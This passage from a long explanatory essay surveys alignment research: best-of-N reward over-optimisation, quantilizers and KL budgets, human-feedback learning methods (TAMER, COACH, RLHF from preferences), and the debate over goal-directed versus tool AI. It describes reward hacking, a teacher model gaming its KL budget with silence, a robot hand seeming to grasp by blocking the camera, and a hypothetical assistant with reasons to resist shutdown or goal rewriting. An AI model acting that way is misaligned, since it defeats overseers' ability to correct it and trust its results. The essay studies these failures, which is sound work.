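| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Reward model and caution | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| | Caution alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
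| | Reward model and caution | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| | Caution alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On two of the benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model at all.

Taylor's inequality helps explain the decline. Raising N from 100 to 512 moves the average chosen answer only from the 99th percentile of scores to the 99.8th, but it increases the maximum factor by which selection can multiply the reward model's mistakes from 100 to 512.

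Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. Developers who can measure true quality on a sample of answers can therefore find the best N by looking for the point where quality changes direction. In one test, the researchers made the score misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about N = 50, a softer rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest got about 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

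Whether a well-chosen N is good enough depends on the measure of success. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured the average true quality of the answers. They proved that a tuned N is optimal only if the base model gives every good answer a reasonable probability. Under weaker assumptions, even a tuned N is suboptimal, and a large N provably leads to gaming. The alternative rule they proposed for accepting or rejecting samples doesn't perform worse as N grows.

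Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measured how often a judge would prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the base model, which they argued is closer to how developers train and test reward models. By this measure, best-of-N with a tuned N is optimal. A large N still leads to gaming, and they too offer a variant that avoids it.

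### A budget instead of a cap

A quantilizer caps the probability of each action separately, whereas the KL penalty that developers of language models use in reinforcement learning limits only the average departure from the reference. If the program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancelling Dora's insurance, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises that to at most 1 in 100, and its KL divergence from the program is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. But a system limited only by a KL budget of 6.6 bits could cancel the insurance about 57% of the time.

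If the reference were Dora herself, who would never cancel, no finite budget would allow cancelling. But the reference is usually a model trained to predict people. If the model gives cancelling a 1 in 10,000 chance, a system that always cancels diverges from it by log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, which a larger budget would allow. Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Hutter and Stuart Russell studied this difference between a person and a learned model of people in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024).

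They analysed an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the human behaves. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in the program expressing it, and the imitator adjusts the weights as it watches the human. They then asked what a reward-seeker could do if its KL divergence from this imitator were capped.

Suppose that something simple to describe happens for the first time, such as the first email ever to arrive from a certain country. For any hypothesis about the human, there is a twin hypothesis that predicts the same behavior until that event and reward maximization afterwards. Both fit the past equally well, so the imitator gives the twin less weight only because the twin takes slightly longer to write down. If the extra length is 20 bits, the imitator still gives about one part in a million of its weight to the reward-seeking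 twins. This penalty is fixed, so more data from before the event would not reduce their share.

The theorem shows that once a simple, unprecedented event occurs, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a small KL budget for the rest of its lifetime. The size of that budget depends on how briefly one can describe the reward, the event and one further number, not on how carefully the humans behaved.

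More training data helps very little. As the record of the past grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen also grows, but more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compared this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy of Mixtral played a student in a written conversation. The system in training played the teacher, and its reward was how positive another program scored the student's replies. KL divergence was measured relative to Mixtral itself. A fixed penalty on each word proved hard to tune, so they instead limited the teacher's total divergence to 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole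 conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher usually got a silent student, and an empty reply counted as neutral, scoring 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation.

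A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they were right, the system stayed within its budget relative to Mixtral but far exceeded it relative to people. Lengthening the conversation didn't weaken the effect, and with the larger budget the share of silent turns rose.

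GPT-3.5, another language model, compared transcripts and chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of pairs and over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%.

The experiment confirms one part of the theory, that a reward-seeker can push a predictor into a simple habit that people don't have, for a small one-time penalty. The theorem also requires that such habits be simple because they maximize reward. The experiment doesn't show this, since silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also far from the ideal imitator, and the result was rude but harmless.

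### Asking for help

Their remedy changes the imitator. A pessimistic imitator keeps every hypothesis about the human that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with whatever is left over the system asks a human what to do. Suppose that two models of Dora remain plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
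|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Fixed-term account | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock fund | 13% | 17% | 13% |
| Cancel the insurance | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask Dora | – | – | 5% |

If either model is right, the imitator never gives an action more probability than Dora would. The KL divergence from Dora is then no larger than the divergence from the imitator, so any budget that holds for the imitator also holds for her. The designers can make the probability that the right model stays on the list as high as they want by setting a low enough plausibility threshold. But a lower threshold keeps more models, so the system has to ask more often.

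An earlier result by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda shows that the requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to build such an imitator for a language model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability among them would be a start, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

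## Teaching machines by human feedback: the experiments from 2001 to 2017

Christiano described his approval-directed agent in 2014 but did not build one. By then, researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning had spent more than a decade training programs on people's praise and blame. They wanted people who couldn't write code to be able to teach machines, and they wanted the machines to learn without thousands of trials.

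### Praise in a chat room and a kitchen

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes an early case, Cobot, a program that took part in the online chat community LambdaMOO. Users could reward or punish what Cobot did, and it treated these signals as ordinary reinforcement learning rewards. In five months, 254 users sent 3,171 rewards and punishments, an average of about a dozen each, and Cobot learned the preferences of some of them.

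People don't give rewards in a way that suits a standard reinforcement learner. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had volunteers teach a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The volunteers used the reward button to guide the robot as well as to grade it, and perhaps to encourage it. A volunteer might reward the robot for facing a bowl, meaning "now pick it up", but the learner would treat facing the bowl as valuable in itself. The volunteers also changed how they gave rewards as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, adds that people gave more praise than blame overall.

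### TAMER

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin designed a learner around the trainer. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, call it TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It receives no score from the game or task, only a person's key presses, one key for good and one for bad. It works in a loop:

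1. The program takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, and the trainer watches.
2. If the trainer presses a key, the program compares that feedback, *h*, with the feedback its model predicted, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. If the trainer presses nothing, the program changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.
3. In the next situation the program takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

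As long as the model ranks the actions in the same order as the trainer does, the program will choose the same ones the trainer would, even if the model doesn't predict the feedback exactly.

In a fast task, a trainer's key press arrives several actions after the one the trainer is judging. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit over recent actions, based on an assumption about how long people take to react. In one experiment, they assumed a delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value equally likely. The program acted about every 0.15 seconds, so the latest action got no credit, the one before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each.

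Unlike a normal reinforcement learner, TAMER doesn't plan for future rewards. A normal learner also has to work out which of its many past actions led to a reward. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already done this work, because she thinks about an action's long-term effects before she presses the key. The program can therefore treat her judgement as a direct measure of whether the action was good, and adding up future judgements would waste computation.

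They tested this first on Tetris, with nine trainers who each practised for two runs before the one that counted.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

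TAMER learned far faster than the other methods, but the last three methods in the table eventually played far better. Most trainers gave up by the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make TAMER play any better.

In the second task, a simulated car between two hills has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people trained cars over runs of 20 attempts. The average TAMER car beat a standard reinforcement learner for the first five attempts, then did about equally well. Cars trained by the best five people stayed ahead throughout, while those trained by the worst five ended somewhat behind. The four trainers with no computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

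The rule in step 3 is almost exactly the one Christiano proposed five years later for an agent that can learn only from examples. The main difference is that TAMER predicts what the trainer will press within a second or so, whereas Christiano wanted a prediction of what she would say after long reflection. TAMER shows that the basic rule works quickly when the person can see at a glance whether an action was good. Christiano conceded that such an agent can be no better than its overseer's judgement, and the gap between 66 lines and 586,103 looks like an example of that limit. But the trainers were also teaching a very simple model, whose limits may account for part of the gap.

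The rule also fails if the trainer doesn't think ahead. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that when trainers grade only the immediate result of each step, TAMER pursues immediate results and learns a bad policy.

### Loops that collect praise

Knox and Stone also studied a possible remedy, which is to let the program plan ahead and add up the human reward it expects over time. They found that this goes wrong because people praise too much.

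Reinforcement learners usually multiply a reward *n* steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, which TAMER uses, only the next reward counts. When γ is near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as the next one.

Suppose Dora's assistant has one receipt left to file. Filing it earns a reward of 1 from Dora and ends the session. Moving another receipt between folders earns 0.5 each time, because Dora likes to see the assistant busy. If the assistant shuffles receipts forever, its discounted total is 0.5 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 the total is 5, compared with 1 for filing the last receipt, so the assistant never finishes. The same is true at any γ above 0.5.

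Knox and Stone named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In tasks that end when the learner reaches a goal, they traced it to people's bias towards giving positive reward, combined with a high discount factor. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), they found that this bias caused problems even in tasks with no end.

The result supports Christiano's decision to have the agent maximize the approval of each action separately. An agent that maximizes the sum of approval has a reason to seek future approval. This can do damage even if the agent isn't clever or deceptive, because Dora's assistant only has to notice that one habit brings more approval than another.

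### Better or worse than usual

TAMER assumes that a trainer has a fixed opinion of each action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Volunteers rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

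The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the last round every dog took the detour. If people judged an action the same way regardless of the dog's earlier behaviour, all three groups would have rated the first step of that detour alike.

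They didn't. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. Reinforcement learning already has a measure of this, called the advantage:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*).

Q is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual, and V is what it can expect if it carries on as usual from the start. In this example, crossing the green is worth 2, the detour 5 and the short route 8. The table shows the advantage of the detour alongside the ratings people gave.

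| What the dog did before | Advantage of the detour (illustrative) | Average rating of the detour's first step |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green | 5 − 2 = +3 | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | 5 − 5 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Took the short route | 5 − 8 = −3 | −10.8 |

People's feedback matched the advantage only roughly. They punished the dog that repeated its detour, though the detour's advantage was zero, and they punished it at least as hard as the dog that had got worse. But the first group clearly differed from the other two, which is hard to explain if people's opinions of the behavior were fixed.

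The advantage also explains why trainers stop giving feedback. Once the dog always takes the short route, V rises to 8 and the advantage of that route falls to 0, so a satisfied trainer has no more feedback to give. In a system that treats feedback as reward, the missing feedback counts as a loss. Cobot's researchers had run into the same problem as their users' feedback dwindled.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It keeps no model of the trainer. Each signal *f* makes the recent action more or less likely:

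change in θ = α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*),

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(*s*, *a*) is the probability of the action, ∇π is the direction in which changing θ raises that probability, and α sets the size of the step. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, the policy is guaranteed to settle at a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. A real trainer can only estimate the advantage, because she has to guess the learner's habits by watching it.

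One of the researchers then trained a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, with a Nintendo Wii controller. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. To teach the hardest one, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined several steps.

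A robot trained with TAMER also lost behavior it had learned. The trainer used a burst of rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove off. TAMER had treated the single reward as a lower grade than the earlier burst, and so had lowered its estimate for staying. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

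The robot trials had one trainer, who knew what the algorithm was designed for, so they are weak evidence of how others would fare. The dog experiment is better evidence, and it bears on the approval proposals. Christiano's V(*a*) is how good an action is on reflection, which shouldn't depend on what the agent did last week. If people's quick ratings do depend on it, a system that learns V(*a*) directly from those ratings will learn the wrong function. Dora might praise a late invoice from an assistant that used to lose them all, and the assistant would learn that late invoices are good.

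### Policy shaping and Deep TAMER

Policy shaping, introduced in 2013 by Griffith, Isbell, Thomaz and others, treats each press of a button as uncertain evidence about which action is right. Suppose a trainer presses the correct button 80% of the time, and the program begins with even odds on whether an action is right. One "good" raises the probability to 80%, and a second raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), about 94%. A "bad" then brings it back to 80%. A careless press therefore does limited damage, and extra praise for an action already almost certainly right changes very little. But according to MacGlashan and colleagues, policy shaping also assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current behaviour.

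TAMER's first version used a simple linear model, which couldn't handle raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network. To shorten the learning, they trained part of the network to compress game screens into 100 numbers before anyone gave feedback. They also used each piece of feedback repeatedly during training, whereas TAMER had used it only once.

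The Deep TAMER experiments used the Atari game *Bowling*, which has a maximum score of 270. The best deep reinforcement learners of the time scored between 35 and 70 on it after days of training. Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER program for 15 minutes, and a typical trainer gave about 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the programs passed their trainers' own scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended with a program that played better than they did. The original TAMER, trained by nine people in the same way, learned nothing useful.

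A program that imitated these trainers would have bowled about as badly as they do. Training on their approval worked better because recognizing a good throw is easier than making one, which was one of Christiano's reasons for expecting his agents to be useful. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the overseer can't recognize a good action. The trainers could recognize one here because they tended to wait until the pins fell before pressing a key. They graded the outcome of each throw, and the program credited that grade to the actions of the previous few seconds. That works in *Bowling*, where the result arrives almost at once, but most important decisions take longer than four seconds to show their results.

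### Comparing clips

In June 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind brought this line of work to large-scale reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from the difficulty of writing down a goal, and cites Bostrom's book and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on what can go wrong. Training a program on a modern game takes thousands of hours of play, more than anyone can watch, but the paper's method needed a person's opinion on less than 1% of it.

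Three processes run at the same time. A policy network plays and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its rewards come from a second network, the reward model, instead of the game. Software picks pairs of video clips of the policy's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and shows them to a person, who says which is better, calls it a tie or declines to judge. The reward model learns to predict those choices.

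The reward model gives a number r̂ to each moment of play. For two clips σ¹ and σ², the method assumes that the chance of a person preferring the first is

P(σ¹ preferred to σ²) = exp(Σ r̂ over σ¹) / [exp(Σ r̂ over σ¹) + exp(Σ r̂ over σ²)].

If the predicted rewards in the first clip add up to 3 and those in the second to 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e³ / (e³ + e²), about 73%. Training adjusts r̂ to minimize the sum of −log P over the choices people made. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which stops one mistaken answer from distorting the model. They trained three reward models, averaged them, and asked people about the pairs on which the three disagreed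 most.

The formula dates from 1952, when Bradley and Terry used it to turn paired comparisons into scores, and chess ratings use the same idea. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had been teaching machines from people's preferences between whole runs of behaviour since 2011, in small problems where the researchers chose by hand what the reward could depend on. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used comparisons of short clips in 2012, but the preferences came from a statistical model, not from people. By using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time.

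"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes an experiment in which people taught eight simulated robot tasks, including running, hopping and balancing a pole, by comparing pairs of short clips of the robot's behavior. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true score, which the method never saw. In a separate test, a program answered the comparisons perfectly from the true score, and with 1,400 such answers the method did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

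Seven Atari games were harder, and took 5,500 human comparisons each. On *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 automated answers were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close. On *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, the method improved play considerably but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. On *Qbert*, the agent trained on human answers couldn't finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game *Enduro*, human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, which an agent exploring at random rarely manages. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

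The method could also teach behaviors for which no score existed. The researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, in under an hour, and 800 to teach another to run on one leg. For the Atari tasks, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labor, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

### A goal learned from approval

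In the report's terms, this system is a goal-directed agent whose goal comes from a model of human judgement. It learns from approval, but it isn't an approval-directed agent. Its policy maximizes the sum of predicted rewards far into the future, with a discount factor of 0.99 for the games and 0.995 for the robots. Raters were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", so they were judging events rather than decisions. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the system learned how to pursue the resulting goal over thousands of steps.

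Comparing clips avoids the problem Knox and Stone had found, in which an agent repeats a loop of actions to collect praise. Even a rater who would praise every action can't prefer both clips in a pair. Adding the same amount to the reward at every moment of two equally long clips doesn't change the formula's prediction of which the rater will prefer. The comparisons therefore can't show whether reward is positive overall, so the researchers shifted the average to zero. They also removed episode endings that depended on how the agent played, so it had nothing to gain by prolonging an episode.

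Loops reappeared in a different form when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. The reward model then learned only part of what mattered, and the policy exploited what it had missed. In *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going forever. Asking for comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of exploitation. In these trials, the comparisons came from a program that had access to the true score.

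When people make the comparisons, the remedy works only if they can see what is wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* describes another experiment, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the evaluators watched from one angle and couldn't tell the difference. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines as visual cues. Some of the program's early attempts had happened to look like success, the evaluators preferred them, and training made them more common. Nothing suggests that the program had any notion of deceiving anyone. Christiano had argued in 2014 that an approval-directed agent has no motive to hide its mistakes, and this experiment shows that training on real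 ratings can produce hidden mistakes without any motive.

### Who cited whom

The preferences paper brought together research on human feedback and research on AI risk. It cites TAMER and COACH as earlier experiments with real human feedback, and explains why their methods were unsuitable. COACH learns only while a person is giving feedback, which is impossible over thousands of hours, and TAMER had handled only simple tasks. The paper also cites the literature on AI risk, and DeepMind's announcement of the work (2017) said that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

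But the paper doesn't cite Christiano's own posts on approval-direction or counterfactual oversight. It borrows the word "overseer" for the person who compares clips, and a reader from robotics couldn't tell that the word had a history.

Papers on human feedback cited AI safety work less often than safety papers cited them. MacGlashan and colleagues cite 24 works, none of them on AI risk. Warnell and colleagues cite the preferences paper, but compare only the practical demands of the two methods. Their own method learned from a few thousand steps of play on an ordinary laptop, while the method in the preferences paper needed a simulator and about 10 million steps.

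## Why most safety writers planned for goal-directed agents

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) started from human judgements but still produced a program that maximized a long sum of rewards. Most safety writers of the time would have expected this. They thought that capable systems would tend to pursue goals, whatever their designers preferred, and that a safety plan had to cover such systems even if a less goal-directed design was possible.

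### From consistent choices to a goal

The case for this view starts in economics, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximizing expected utility. One condition forbids circular preferences. Suppose Dora's assistant has booked a touring company for a Saturday. It prefers Sunday to Saturday, Friday to Sunday and Saturday to Friday, and it will pay £10 for each change to a day it prefers. The company can move the booking to Sunday, then to Friday, then back to Saturday, and the theatre will have paid £30 to end up with its original booking.

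A system that never wastes resources in this way has to choose consistently, so safety writers took the expected-utility maximizer as their model of a very capable machine. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that real machines would become more like this model. In a talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a chess program that should also play checkers. Before each move it has to decide which game to play, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides.

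In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro predicted that systems able to improve themselves would clarify their goals and write them down as a utility function. Almost all of them would guard that function against changes, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in advanced systems of any design unless someone deliberately counteracted them. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), he added that a system might copy itself and spread the copies out so that losing one would matter less.

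In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two theses. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

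Dora's assistant, for example, aims to maximise the bank balance on 31 December. Its best plan, which includes cancelling the fire insurance, has an expected balance of £11,385. If Dora switches the assistant off before it does anything, the balance stays at £10,000. Staying on therefore raises the expected balance by £1,385, which gives the assistant a reason to avoid being switched off, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. If Dora rewrote the goal to rule out touching the insurance, the assistant would buy the stock fund instead, for an expected balance of £10,800. That is £585 less than its current plan would give, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the rewrite.

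Bostrom allowed that an agent might sometimes change its own goals, either to make its promises credible to others or to save the resources needed to store a complicated goal. He also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. He wrote that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, but most have good instrumental reasons to do it.

The argument is strong for any agent whose goal extends some way into the future, and it applies even if the assistant has no malice. But it doesn't show that a capable system will have such a goal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes an agent that already has preferences, and a predictor scored on its next answer may have none about what happens afterwards. The usual definitions made this gap easy to miss. In MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a machine is more intelligent than humans only if it can achieve goals more effectively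 in a wider range of environments, so an excellent predictor without goals wouldn't qualify.

### The argument over tool AI

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky criticized this gap in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people had repeatedly asked it to assess the institute, which became MIRI in 2013. Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. One of his main objections was that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

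His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Users who dislike the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described both kinds of system as two-step programs:

1. Calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. An agent then carries out the action. A tool instead shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives.

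If Dora's assistant were a tool that only made suggestions, it would still rank cancelling the insurance first, because it would still be maximizing the wrong quantity. But Dora would see the suggestion and reject it.

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracles the institute discussed. He thought its writers pictured an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, or as one carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool would have no wants, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. It might still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first by mistake.

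He agreed that maximizers were dangerous. He thought that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked an AI's goal and found it safe, letting it reshape the world would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. But unlike the institute, he concluded that developers should avoid building such agents rather than try to perfect their goals. A capable tool might even help solve the goal problem, making the institute's earlier work on it unnecessary.

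Karnofsky also answered the objections he had heard most often. One was that a self-improving system must become an agent, and he replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Another was that a tool would need to act to gather data, and he replied that it could take its data as fixed and recommend collecting more.

The remaining reply was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky answered that a programmer reckless enough to do so would also ignore any theory of safe goals, because applying it would slow the project down. He thought the right defence would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His argument is strong for the reckless programmer but weaker for a careful company that builds an agent because customers want one, since that company might use a theory of safe goals if it had one.

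Karnofsky was most bothered that he could find almost no public explanation of why advanced AI would have to be an agent. The premise seemed "to be simply assumed", including in Omohundro's paper. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director of the institute, which was the main organization that planned around agents. After reading a draft, he generally agreed in May 2012 that each complaint was either correct, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. He put the complaint about tools in the second group, acknowledging that the institute had not clearly defended its premise in print.

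Yudkowsky replied within a few months, objecting that the English phrase "just make suggestions" did not specify a program. In an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a loop that predicts the result of every possible action and reports the best one (GiveWell, 2011). Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can try every action. Even for a Rubik's cube, where any particular solution can be checked exactly, researchers needed about 30 years to prove that 20 moves are enough to solve any position. A tool that planned better than humanity would have to do original research and write its own code, and the design left out how it would do this.

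He then asked how a tool would choose its explanations. He borrowed a commenter's example in which a sick person asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the designers reward the tool for giving readers accurate beliefs, a self-fulfilling gloomy forecast can score well. If they reward it for good results, it may lie to bring them about.

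This objection assumes that the tool chooses its words for their effect on the reader. *Superintelligence 16*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, suggests that the tool should instead search for the plan that would work best if someone carried it out. A plan that sounds terrible then scores as well as an attractive one with the same results, so persuasive wording doesn't raise a plan's score. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle later relied on a similar idea.

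The repair doesn't help a user who can't judge the plan. In *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, an AI proposes two ways to prevent human suffering: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone can choose between those. But Yudkowsky's example was a DNA sequence that the tool predicts will produce a cancer-curing protein. People might be unable to check even how the protein folds, let alone what else it does. Christiano's approval-directed agent has the same weakness.

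Yudkowsky conceded that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that the idea was so obvious that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had not proposed it, and most software doesn't work that way. Computers reallocate memory and trading programs place orders without a person approving each action.

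Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examined the hope for tools, meaning software that "simply does what it is programmed to do", in a passage quoted in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020). All software does this in a trivial sense. If the phrase means doing what the programmers intended, ordinary software often fails, and a powerful general intelligence could too. According to the reading group's notes, Bostrom also seemed to argue that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so powerful tools would share many of the dangers of agents.

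One member of the group answered that this depends on how transparent the search is. Someone who pauses an ordinary constraint solver can predict its next steps exactly, and no hidden agent will appear inside it. The member was less confident about neural networks. Karnofsky's argument also relied on programmers being able to separate calculation from execution. They can always display a network's output instead of acting on it, but they don't write the steps that produce it.

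### Why someone might build an agent anyway

Even a safe tool might not make the world safe. *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, reports Bostrom's view that anyone who can make a good oracle can probably also make a generally capable AI. According to the later notes, a tool keeps a person in every decision. If people are slow or scarce compared with machines, their employers have a reason to replace them with machines. Some people who answered Karnofsky added that a single agent could cause the problem, however many tools there were.

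Trading illustrates the pressure to build AI systems that act on their own. A system that only suggests trades to a person can be useful to a long-term investor, but it cannot compete for opportunities that last a few microseconds. If the safe design costs its owner money, the owner is paying for safety that benefits other people.

Christiano took this pressure seriously too. In his 2021 interview with Filan, he said that if handing work to AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people may have no good way to opt out, even if they are uneasy about the results. He called this a potentially very hard coordination problem. He therefore looked for safe designs that could compete with unsafe ones, whereas many at MIRI concluded that someone had to learn how to make agents safe.

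Planning for agents is therefore reasonable even for someone who thinks tools are possible and safer. Its value depends on how likely someone is to build an agent and on whether the planning would help if they did. Karnofsky's argument about reckless programmers concerns the second condition, which the early writers gave less attention.

### Agendas and money

Three AI safety research agendas appeared within two years of Christiano's post on approval-directed agents. If the field had ignored imitation and approval, both ideas should be missing from those agendas.

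| Agenda | Number of topics | Topics closest to the minority's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | 6 | None |
| MIRI, 2016 | 8 | Robust human imitation, informed oversight, mild optimization |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | 5 | Scalable oversight |

Four of the six topics in the 2014 agenda belonged to "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for the theory of systems that dependably pursue whatever goals they have. But this is weak evidence that MIRI neglected other approaches. Christiano published his first post on approval-direction on 1 December 2014, and Taylor's work on quantilizers came out the following year, so Soares and Fallenstein had little or no time to take either into account.

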